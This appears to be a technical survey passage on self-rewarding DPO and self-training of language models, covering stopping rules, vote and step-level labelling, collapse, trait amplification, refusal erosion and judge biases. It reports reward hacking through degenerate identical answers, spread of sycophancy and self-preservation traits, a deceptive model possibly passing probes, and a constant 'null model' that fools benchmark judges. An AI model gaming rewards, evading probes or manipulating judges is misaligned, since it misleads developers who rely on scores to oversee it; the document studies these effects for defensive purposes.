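The held-out prompts used to decide when to stop training should not also be used to measure the final results. Chu and colleagues stopped when their average benchmark scores began to fall, then reported the best checkpoint's scores on the same benchmarks. This makes the results look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

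If no held-out test is available, a developer can measure how much new material each round contains. Wang, Li and colleagues fit a small language model to the previous round's data, then calculate

$$C_t = \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data from round $t$ and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average negative log-probability per token. If the new data resembles the old, the small model predicts both equally well and $C_t$ is close to zero. They stop when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. If it starts at 0.40 nats per token, for example, the threshold is 0.04.

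The rule was tested on six self-training methods, most of which do not use DPO. Over 15 rounds on MATH problems, all six improved, levelled off and then declined.

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Average round selected |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 15 rounds | 39.0% | 15.0 |
| Stop when $C_t$ stays low | 46.3% | 6.3 |
| Stop when held-out accuracy stops improving | 47.0% | 7.7 |
| Best checkpoint in hindsight | 47.2% | 7.7 |

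Either rule avoids most of the decline. Held-out accuracy worked at least as well as $C_t$ for every method, so $C_t$ is mainly useful where answers are hard to check. But $C_t$ measures novelty, not quality, so it would also rise if a model began to write nonsense, which would be new to the small model. Nobody has shown that the $C_t$ rule works for self-rewarding DPO on open-ended prompts, where a developer would need it most.

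Outside labels may still help when self-labelled rounds stop helping. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three self-labelled rounds of DPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%. A single round with verified answers reached 46.6%, and adding a final verified round raised accuracy to about 53%.

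## Adapting the procedure to mathematics and reasoning

Yuan and colleagues' original procedure helped least with mathematics and reasoning, probably partly because of how it labels responses. The grading instructions give points for relevance, coverage and organisation, but a calculation can have all three and still be wrong.

Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed of a cyclist who rides to a town at 30 km/h and back at 20 km/h. One response says only that if the town is 60 km away, the trip takes 2 + 3 = 5 hours, so the average is 120 ÷ 5 = 24 km/h. Another restates the question, defines average speed, averages 30 and 20 in three numbered steps and ends with a clear summary. Its answer of 25 km/h is wrong, but a judge that doesn't redo the calculation could easily give it the higher score. Proofs are even harder to judge, because one invalid step can ruin a proof while barely changing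 the impression it makes.

Two methods keep DPO but replace the overall score. One has the model compare individual steps. The other has the model answer the same question many times and treats the most common answer as the preferred one.

### Judging one step at a time

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4o's judgements of mathematical solutions agreed with people's. Agreement was 0.32 when GPT-4o scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. The two conditions differed in both the amount of text judged and the form of the judgement, so the results don't show which mattered more.

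In their method, the model builds each solution as follows:

1. It writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares the candidates in pairs, and each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins.
3. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. If all six have the same score, the model discards the previous step and tries again from there.
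4. The chosen step joins the solution, and the process repeats until the solution is complete.

In the cyclist problem, one candidate step might calculate the time for each leg while another averages the two speeds. DPO then trains on that pair of steps, with the question and all earlier steps as the prompt. This lowers the probability of only the rejected step, whereas training on whole solutions lowers the probability of every step in the rejected solution, including any correct ones.

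The starting data relied heavily on outside supervision. Zhang and colleagues took 28,889 problems with solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and had OpenAI's o1 model divide the solutions into steps. To make judging examples, they trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on reasoning steps, and used it to find good and bad candidates for the same step. o1 then compared each pair and explained its choice. They kept a pair only if o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict in both orders, which left 4,179 examples. Together, the two sets were nearly seven times as large as Yuan and colleagues' seed data. The three self-rewarding rounds that followed used only 400, 800 and 1,200 questions, with no outside labels.

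They tested Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 only 40, so the table also gives the average for the four larger benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Model and labels | All six: after seed data | All six: after three rounds | Larger four: after seed data | Larger four: after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
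| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| 7B, steps | 51.3 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| 72B, steps | 55.9 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 |

Step labels gave better results at both model sizes, but the advantage is smaller than the six-benchmark average suggests. For the 72B model, about four-fifths of the improvement comes from solving three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. The seed data raised the 7B model's six-benchmark average by 15.2 points, from 36.1 to 51.3, while the three self-rewarding rounds added only 4.4.

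The model's judgement did not improve over the rounds. The 7B model's accuracy on 500 held-out pairs of steps rose from 57.2% to 92.8% after training on the seed data and was 92.2% after the last round. These pairs had passed the same filter as the training examples, so they were probably easier than the comparisons in a real round. Over the rounds, the 72B model's average number of steps on MATH also fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average step became more than 50% longer. The judge may prefer candidates that get more done in one step.

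### Letting the most common answer decide

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, score responses by voting rather than with a judging prompt. The model answers each problem $k$ times, and each response gets one vote for every sample with the same final answer, including itself. The reasoning is that correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to scatter across many.

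If $V(y)$ is the number of votes for response $y$, the chosen response $y_w$ is one with the most votes and the rejected response $y_l$ is one with the fewest. The pair counts only if $V(y_w)$ reaches a threshold, and its weight in the loss is

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

With ten samples and a threshold of five votes, the cyclist problem could turn out in several ways.

| Answers in km/h | Chosen | Rejected | Weight |
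|---|---|---|---|
| 24 six times, 25 three times, 50 once | 24 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 24 four times, 25 four times, 50 twice | None | None | – |
| 25 seven times, 50 twice, 24 once | 25 | 24 | 0.6 |

In the top row, the label is right, but the pair teaches the model to avoid a rare slip rather than the common mistake of averaging the speeds. In the bottom row, most samples contain that mistake, so the only correct response becomes the rejected one. The wrong pair also has more weight than the right one, because the model is more consistent when it is wrong. Raising the threshold to seven votes would not help, because only the wrong pair would remain.

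Prasad and colleagues multiply the usual DPO loss by $w$ and add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B for two rounds, with eight samples per problem. They took training problems from GSM8K and MATH, without the answers, and generated more problems with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The table gives test accuracy for a single answer after two rounds.

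| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Separate reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers, with votes on new problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Training with majority votes gave results so close to training with correct answers that the differences could be due to chance. The rejected responses were important, since ordinary fine-tuning on the majority solutions reached only 56.7% on GSM8K. The weighting mattered less, as the model still reached 62.6% without it.

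A higher vote threshold leaves fewer but better preference pairs. On MATH, raising it from a tenth of the votes to half cut the first round's data from 6,700 pairs to 1,800, but test accuracy rose from 15.4% to 17.4%. At seven-tenths, fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's.

A third round added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH. The GSM8K results suggest this was because the generation-verification gap was closing. When the model answered each test problem eight times and the most common answer was used, accuracy was 71.5% after the first round and 71.1% after the second, while single-answer accuracy was rising towards that level.

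### How long the gains last

Repeated DPO on self-labelled mathematics often peaks early. In *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), one round of DPO on pairs labelled by the model's own confidence raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 71.2% to 75.0%, and a second round lowered it to 71.4%. With labels from the model's written judgements, accuracy rose to 74.0% after the first round and fell to 72.4% after the second. The second-round falls amount to only 18 and 8 problems, and GSM8K scores held steady. The CREAM experiments showed a much clearer decline, with five rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with DPO cutting Llama 3's GSM8K score by 19 points.

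The longest experiments use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model answers each problem in a batch many times, each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1, and training updates the model immediately. The labels therefore change at every step, whereas in iterative DPO they change once per round. This probably lets the model learn to exploit a flaw in the labels sooner, so the step counts below don't translate into DPO rounds.

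In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other benchmarks rose as fast as it did when training with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, roughly halfway through the first pass over the problems, and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This fully satisfied the training objective, because identical answers always agree.

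He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on the model's agreement or confidence. They tuned each method separately, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Their theory treats this as another case of sharpening. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, fully optimising the majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates, whether or not it is right. They also used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one problem per run. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and in the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse.

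How soon this happens depends heavily on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used reinforcement learning and found that majority votes helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B got worse from the start with every self-derived reward tested.

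Rahman and colleagues made a weak starting model usable by training Llama 3.2 3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. After that, the model improved with majority votes. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning did not work.

Developers can also delay or avoid the collapse during training. Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

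- stopping when accuracy peaks on a small labelled set, for which 1% of DAPO was enough
- taking all the votes from the starting model, so that the labels can't drift
- training on the easiest third of the problems, which can be the ones with the largest majorities

Fixed labels kept training stable and performed about as well as updated ones. Training on the easy problems gave results close to those from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. This fits *Co-rewarding* (2025), another reinforcement learning study, in which vote accuracy fell most on harder questions.

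He and colleagues found that training was also stable on very small datasets. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The size of the majority doesn't show when to stop training, because it keeps growing as accuracy falls.

### Why wrong votes can still help

One result from He and colleagues seems to contradict the rest. They trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, and the model still improved on other benchmarks. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Reinforcement learning adds up the gradients from a batch of problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. One wrong label therefore does little harm unless many others push the model in the same direction.

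For five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error, after correcting for sampling noise. Reversing 20% of the correct labels at random left the direction unchanged, with a cosine similarity of about 1. Reversing 20% according to response length reduced the similarity to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct one.

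This favours votes over a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long solutions. Wrong votes mostly come from difficulties specific to one problem, so they tend to cancel. Errors caused by a widespread misconception, such as averaging the two speeds, are the exception. The same reasoning should apply to DPO, which also sums gradients over batches, but Wilson and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning.

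Training with correct answers still gave a better final model than training with votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on 500 MATH problems had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct answers and to 77.2% with votes. Small errors accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict, and doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

### When a check replaces the judge

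Self-labels are unnecessary when a program can check the response. It can compare a final answer with a key, run code against a test suite, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Responses that pass become chosen and those that fail become rejected, with no change to DPO. He and colleagues point out that such checks, unlike votes and self-judgements, stay equally reliable as the model changes. If only some problems have known answers, Prasad and colleagues' results favour using those answers and relying on votes for the rest.

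A response can pass a check and still be wrong. A wrong argument can reach the right number, a test suite can miss a bug, and a proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Generating more responses makes such false passes more likely. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that in iterative DPO with an answer checker, extra samples per problem brought diminishing gains and more false passes. Correcting the model's failed attempts and checking the results worked at least as well as drawing 16 samples, with about a fifth of the computation.

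Ordinary written proofs are the hardest case because they have no short answer to vote on and no program to check them, so they still need some form of judging. Judges can work well when checking is easy. He and colleagues had a small instruction-tuned model check its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles during reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning, training with a judge that had no access to the answers came within 0.1 points of training with an answer key. But the answer key gave better results when the starting model usually failed the training problems.

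## Detecting unwanted traits that grow across rounds

A judge's consistent preferences can change how a model behaves as well as how accurate it is. Suppose some of a model's answers flatter the user, and the model slightly favours those answers when it judges. Each self-rewarding round then trains the model to flatter more, and the next round starts from that model. Any trait that a judge favours could spread in the same way, and growing answer length may be one example.

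In a 2024 online discussion of Yuan and colleagues' paper, one reader suggested that if a model were already deceptive, it might give itself training data that made it more deceptive. The reader also worried that chance errors in the model's grading could push later models in odd directions.

### How a slight preference adds up

Suppose 20% of a model's responses flatter the user. When one response in a pair is flattering and the other isn't, the judge picks the flattering one 55% of the time. If $q$ is the share of flattering responses and $a$ is how often the judge picks them from mixed pairs, their share among the chosen responses is

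$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)a = q + (2a-1)\,q(1-q)$$

which is 21.6% here. A model that learnt to imitate the chosen responses exactly would reach 25% after three rounds and 40% after ten.

DPO can move much faster. When 55% of labels favour flattering responses, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the log-odds of a flattering response by about 2 nats, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. The odds multiply again every round if each round starts from the previous round's model, but only once if each round restarts from the initial model.

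| Rounds | Imitating chosen responses | DPO, weights carried over | DPO, restarting each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 23% | 93% | 65% |
| 3 | 25% | 99% | 65% |

The DPO columns show exact solutions, and real training usually stops well short of them. The example also assumes that the judge's preference stays at 55%. A self-rewarding judge changes with the model, so its preference could strengthen or fade.

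*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports this kind of growth with a reward model trained on data that favoured bold text and lists. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 pairs left a Llama 3 model about as biased towards this formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000 pairs did, and later rounds made the bias stronger. The bias grew even though the reward model was separate from the model being trained and never changed.

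### Seven traits over repeated training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, then tested whether it grew as each new model trained on its predecessor's outputs. The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, a mystical and effusive tone they call bliss, and misalignment, which they seeded with risky financial advice.

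For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts for the trait and for coherence, each from 1 to 100. A trait counted as growing if any model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the seeded model. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scores, but slow growth could go uncounted, since a trait that gained two points a round would take eight rounds to qualify.

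| Training method | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chat answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on free-form documents | Initial model | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous round's model | Reliable growth, but very little for misalignment |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly no growth |

The rare cases of growth under supervised fine-tuning were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the runs in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the seeded model and changed only the later random seeds, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model. Growth also tended to ruin the answers, and one model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

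The DPO experiments covered four traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When weights were carried over between rounds, bliss grew strongly, superstitious optimism grew in most settings and misanthropy grew moderately. Most of these models still gave coherent answers, though their sentences became much shorter. This makes DPO the most worrying of the three methods, because a model can change a lot and still seem to work normally.

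When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round. Roe and colleagues conclude that restarting eliminates the problem, but some of the difference may come from the amount of training. A restarted model trains on only one round's pairs, typically between 40 and 160, while a model that keeps its weights has trained on the pairs from every round.

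Carrying weights over is also not enough to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they fine-tuned one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses seems to matter too.

Unlike self-rewarding, the DPO experiment had no judge. The newest model's response was always the chosen one, to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. In ordinary self-rewarding, both responses come from the same model, so no trait is automatically favoured. The experiment is closer to Temporal Self-Rewarding, which carries weights over from one round to the next and often uses the initial model's responses as the rejected ones. Any trait that has appeared since the first round, wanted or not, will then be more common among the chosen responses.

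### Traits that come with better answers

A trait can spread even if the judge marks answers down for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers tended to mention AI and its worse ones did not, mainly when the prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

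In 41.21% of pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When GPT-4.1 compared otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human labellers produced much the same imbalance. After DPO, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19.4% to 100%. A preference pair records which answer is better but not why, so training reinforced the keyword along with the qualities that made the chosen answers better.

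Nine other traits also spread, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues tested these by sampling several answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, without retraining the model. In another test of this kind, answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, yet picking the best of 16 raised the keyword's rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. The rate did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

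The reward models that limited use of the keyword also limited the gains in quality. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. With two of them, the share of answers mentioning AI peaked at 59% and 67%, but win rates against the original model reached only 64% and 70%. With the third, the win rate passed 90%, but every answer mentioned AI.

They also retrained the reward model on fresh responses over five iterations, each of which restarted from the initial model. The keyword spread quickly in the first three iterations, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, when the win rate also improved more slowly. Restarting therefore offers little protection if the initial model already links a trait to quality.

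The trade-off may be partly due to the experiment's design. The model had learnt to write its best answers with the keyword, so discouraging the keyword also discouraged good answers. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such links arise in normal training. The labels also came from GPT-4.1 rather than the model itself, but a self-rewarding judge would have the same difficulty separating a trait from quality, and might also favour the trait.

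### Traits hidden in the labels

Checking preference pairs for visible signs of a trait may not be enough, because a model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. This is called subliminal learning. For example, a student model fine-tuned on number sequences from a teacher model that prefers cats may come to prefer cats too. The cause is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

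Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, showed that labels alone can carry a trait. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as the student and one as the judge, and instructed the judge to love a particular animal. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence. For each continuation, the researchers measured how much the instructions raised the probability the judge assigned to it. The continuations with the largest and smallest increases formed the preference pair.

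After training the student on these pairs with DPO, Magistrali and colleagues asked it to choose its favourite animal from five. The table shows how often the student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a control model did.

| Judge's animal | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The effect was clear for cats and lions but not for pandas. The abstract reports that it grows stronger over repeated rounds, but this happened only with supervised fine-tuning. In the second round of DPO, the difference in preference between models trained on original and reversed labels shrank by 38% for cats and 28% for lions. Transfer was also weaker and less consistent when the judge simply named the continuation it preferred, which is closer to how most model judges work.

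In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge and a student need to be related for the judge's preference to transfer. They trained small Llama and Qwen models by reinforcement learning to write invented words or numbers, using scores from a judge that favoured a certain animal. When the judge came from the student's base model, the preference transferred in 18 of 46 experiments, but the effects were small and rarely changed the student's answers. When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any individual experiment. Larger judges did no better, even when they came from the student's family.

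Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that specially selected pairs from a public preference dataset passed on sycophancy or misalignment to several different models through DPO.

In self-rewarding, the judge and student match as closely as possible because they are the same model. But in the animal-preference experiments, the judge had a preference that the student lacked. A self-rewarding judge has only the traits that the model already has, plus any that the judging prompt encourages, so hidden transfer is more likely to strengthen an existing trait than to introduce a new one. None of these experiments tested that case directly.

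### Few direct safety evaluations

Few studies appear to have directly tested the safety of models trained by self-rewarding DPO. Such tests would be useful because, under Yuan and colleagues' grading instructions, a refusal would score badly even when it was the right response. If the prompts included harmful requests, training could teach the model to refuse less often.

Other forms of self-training have weakened refusals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes coding tasks and learns by solving them. All the models were less safe afterwards, and safety declined gradually over runs of 200 steps. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports similar results for three models and two self-training algorithms, including Absolute Zero. The models initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests,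 but refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much larger change. They had a model answer prompts with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent", then trained it to respond the same way without the cue. They repeated this with each updated model, using 20 harmful prompts that the original model had declined or answered safely. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%. Compliance did not rise in this way when the cue was "Do not help with my request".

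Training on harmless prompts had this effect when an algorithm selected the prompts, but not when they were randomly generated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the training epoch with the highest harmfulness scores, so their figures show how bad the problem can get rather than what is typical. Their experiments also used no preference pairs or judgements. Still, the results show that harmless prompts and safe starting answers don't guarantee a safe model, so developers need to test the model as well as the data.

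Self-training can also optimise directly for safety. *SDGO* (2025) uses a model's own judgements of harm as its reward. The model gains a point for responding safely to a request it recognises as harmful, and loses a point for a harmful response. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a self-play method with rewards from a separate safety model. The trained model did better on 8 of 11 measures even when a different safety model did the scoring. Self-training therefore doesn't have to make models less safe, but a developer shouldn't expect a model to stay safe if the reward doesn't account for safety.

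### Checks to run each round

The easiest check is to compare, before training, how often each trait of concern appears in chosen and rejected responses. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, this would have exposed the problem immediately, because the trait appeared in 41.21% of chosen responses and 0.12% of rejected ones. A slight preference is harder to detect. Distinguishing a judge that picks the response with the trait 55% of the time from one with no preference takes about 400 pairs in which only one response has the trait.

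This check cannot detect a trait hidden in the labels, so the developer should also test the model after every round. Each test should use the same prompts, the same sampling settings and the same outside judge to score the answers. Roe and colleagues suggest tracking unwanted traits that are likely to please people, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. A separate set of harmful requests can show whether the model still refuses when it should.

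Developers should compare each model with the initial model as well as the previous one. In the imitation example, flattery rises by only 1.6 percentage points in the first round, and the developer would need about 4,900 responses from each model for the difference to exceed the margin of error. After three rounds the rise is about 5 points, and 520 responses from each model are enough. Probes still detect only the traits someone thought to test for, and a deceptive model might give reassuring answers to them.

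If a trait is growing, restarting each round from the initial model is a reasonable first response. The model can still improve, as SynPO made steady gains while restarting every round. But the developer should keep running the probes, because restarting does not correct a biased judge or remove a link between a trait and quality.

Outside labels can help identify the cause. People can label a few hundred pairs from each round without seeing the model's choices. Another model could do this more cheaply, but it might miss the same problems as the first. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that safety judges share a blind spot and recommends audits that don't rely on those judges.

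If people show no preference for the trait but the model does, the judge is probably the cause, and the developer can change the judging prompt or use another judge. If people also choose the responses with the trait, those responses may be better in other ways, in which case a new judge is unlikely to help. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that gave lower scores to responses with the keyword, and the keyword still spread when they kept the highest-scoring answers. A more direct remedy would be to add pairs of equally good responses in which only the rejected one has the trait, though they did not test this.

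## Checking whether a higher benchmark score means a better model

In most self-rewarding experiments, one model judge labels the training data and another grades the trained model. If both judges score answers higher for the same feature, such as a closing summary, training makes that feature more common and the benchmark score rises, whether or not the answers are better.

Suppose people judge a model's answers to be equally good before and after training, but 70% of the new answers end with an extra summary. If the benchmark judge picks an answer with a summary 65% of the time and otherwise picks either answer equally often, the new model's win rate against the old one is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60.5%. A reader who sees only the win rate can't tell that it rose because of the summaries and not because the answers got better.

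Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used reinforcement learning to train an image generator on scores from the part of the same model that interprets images. The model's own scores rose while the average rating from three independent scorers fell. Performance on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points when the scoring weights stayed frozen and by 9.4 when they changed along with the generator. A developer who saw only the model's own scores would have thought it was improving. The size of these effects may not carry over to text or DPO.

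### Judges related to the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Then the three models judged the resulting students against one another. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to judge $i$'s student, the leakage score for two judges is

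$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right], \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}, \quad \bar W_j = \frac{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%. The table shows average scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

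| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series of the same family judged | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The DPO result is fairly reassuring, but it comes from a single round of training. Some methods are also more closely linked to the judge. SynPO, for example, uses seed answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

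A low leakage score doesn't show that a judge is fair, because the formula only compares two judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored about zero when compared with each other, although both scored high when compared with Gemini. The near-zero score may only mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences.

Judges can favour their own students' answers without being able to identify them. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, they did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' styles did differ. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic differences cut the GPT–Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

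### Biases towards style and flattery

Judges can also share preferences unrelated to who produced the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write pairs of answers to 100 queries. The answers in each pair differed mainly in that feature, and three people compared them.

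Four reward models differed from the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was more than half for pairs testing jargon or vagueness, but only about 15% for pairs testing lists. Three commercial models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

These rates probably overstate disagreement on ordinary pairs, which usually differ in more substantial ways. But in a late self-rewarding round, when the model's responses are nearly equal in quality, they may differ only in style.

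Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some of the biases by training the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. A developer who corrects one bias should therefore check the others again.

### What length control corrects

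Length is the bias that benchmarks most often correct for. With its length term included, the regression behind AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate gives the model's answer a predicted chance of winning of

$$q = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the comparison model's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across the prompts, and $\phi$ is the estimated effect of length. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. The other terms describe the strength of the two models and the difficulty of the instruction.

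Suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the difficulty term is zero. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the comparison model's, its predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.76)$, or about 51%. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 40%.

Dubois and colleagues found that this correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is good evidence that the corrected benchmark ranks different models sensibly, but weaker evidence that it can rank versions of the same model from two training rounds, which may differ by only a few points.

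The correction also depends on the length difference between a model's answers and the comparison model's varying from answer to answer. If training makes every answer longer by about the same amount, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. It will then attribute most of the advantage to quality, because Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of $\phi$. They added the penalty to prevent a trick in which a developer cuts a model's weaker answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. On GPT-4's answers, the trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

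Length control leaves every other bias in place, including those towards lists, jargon and flattery. A developer could add terms for these to the regression, but not for features nobody has thought to measure.

### High scores for a constant answer

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether a model could score well without answering the questions. Their "null model" returned the same text for every prompt. Ordinary persuasive text, such as a claim to meet all the judge's criteria, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. They then wrote text that confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers, and improved it with an automated search that did not use the benchmark's prompts.

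| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

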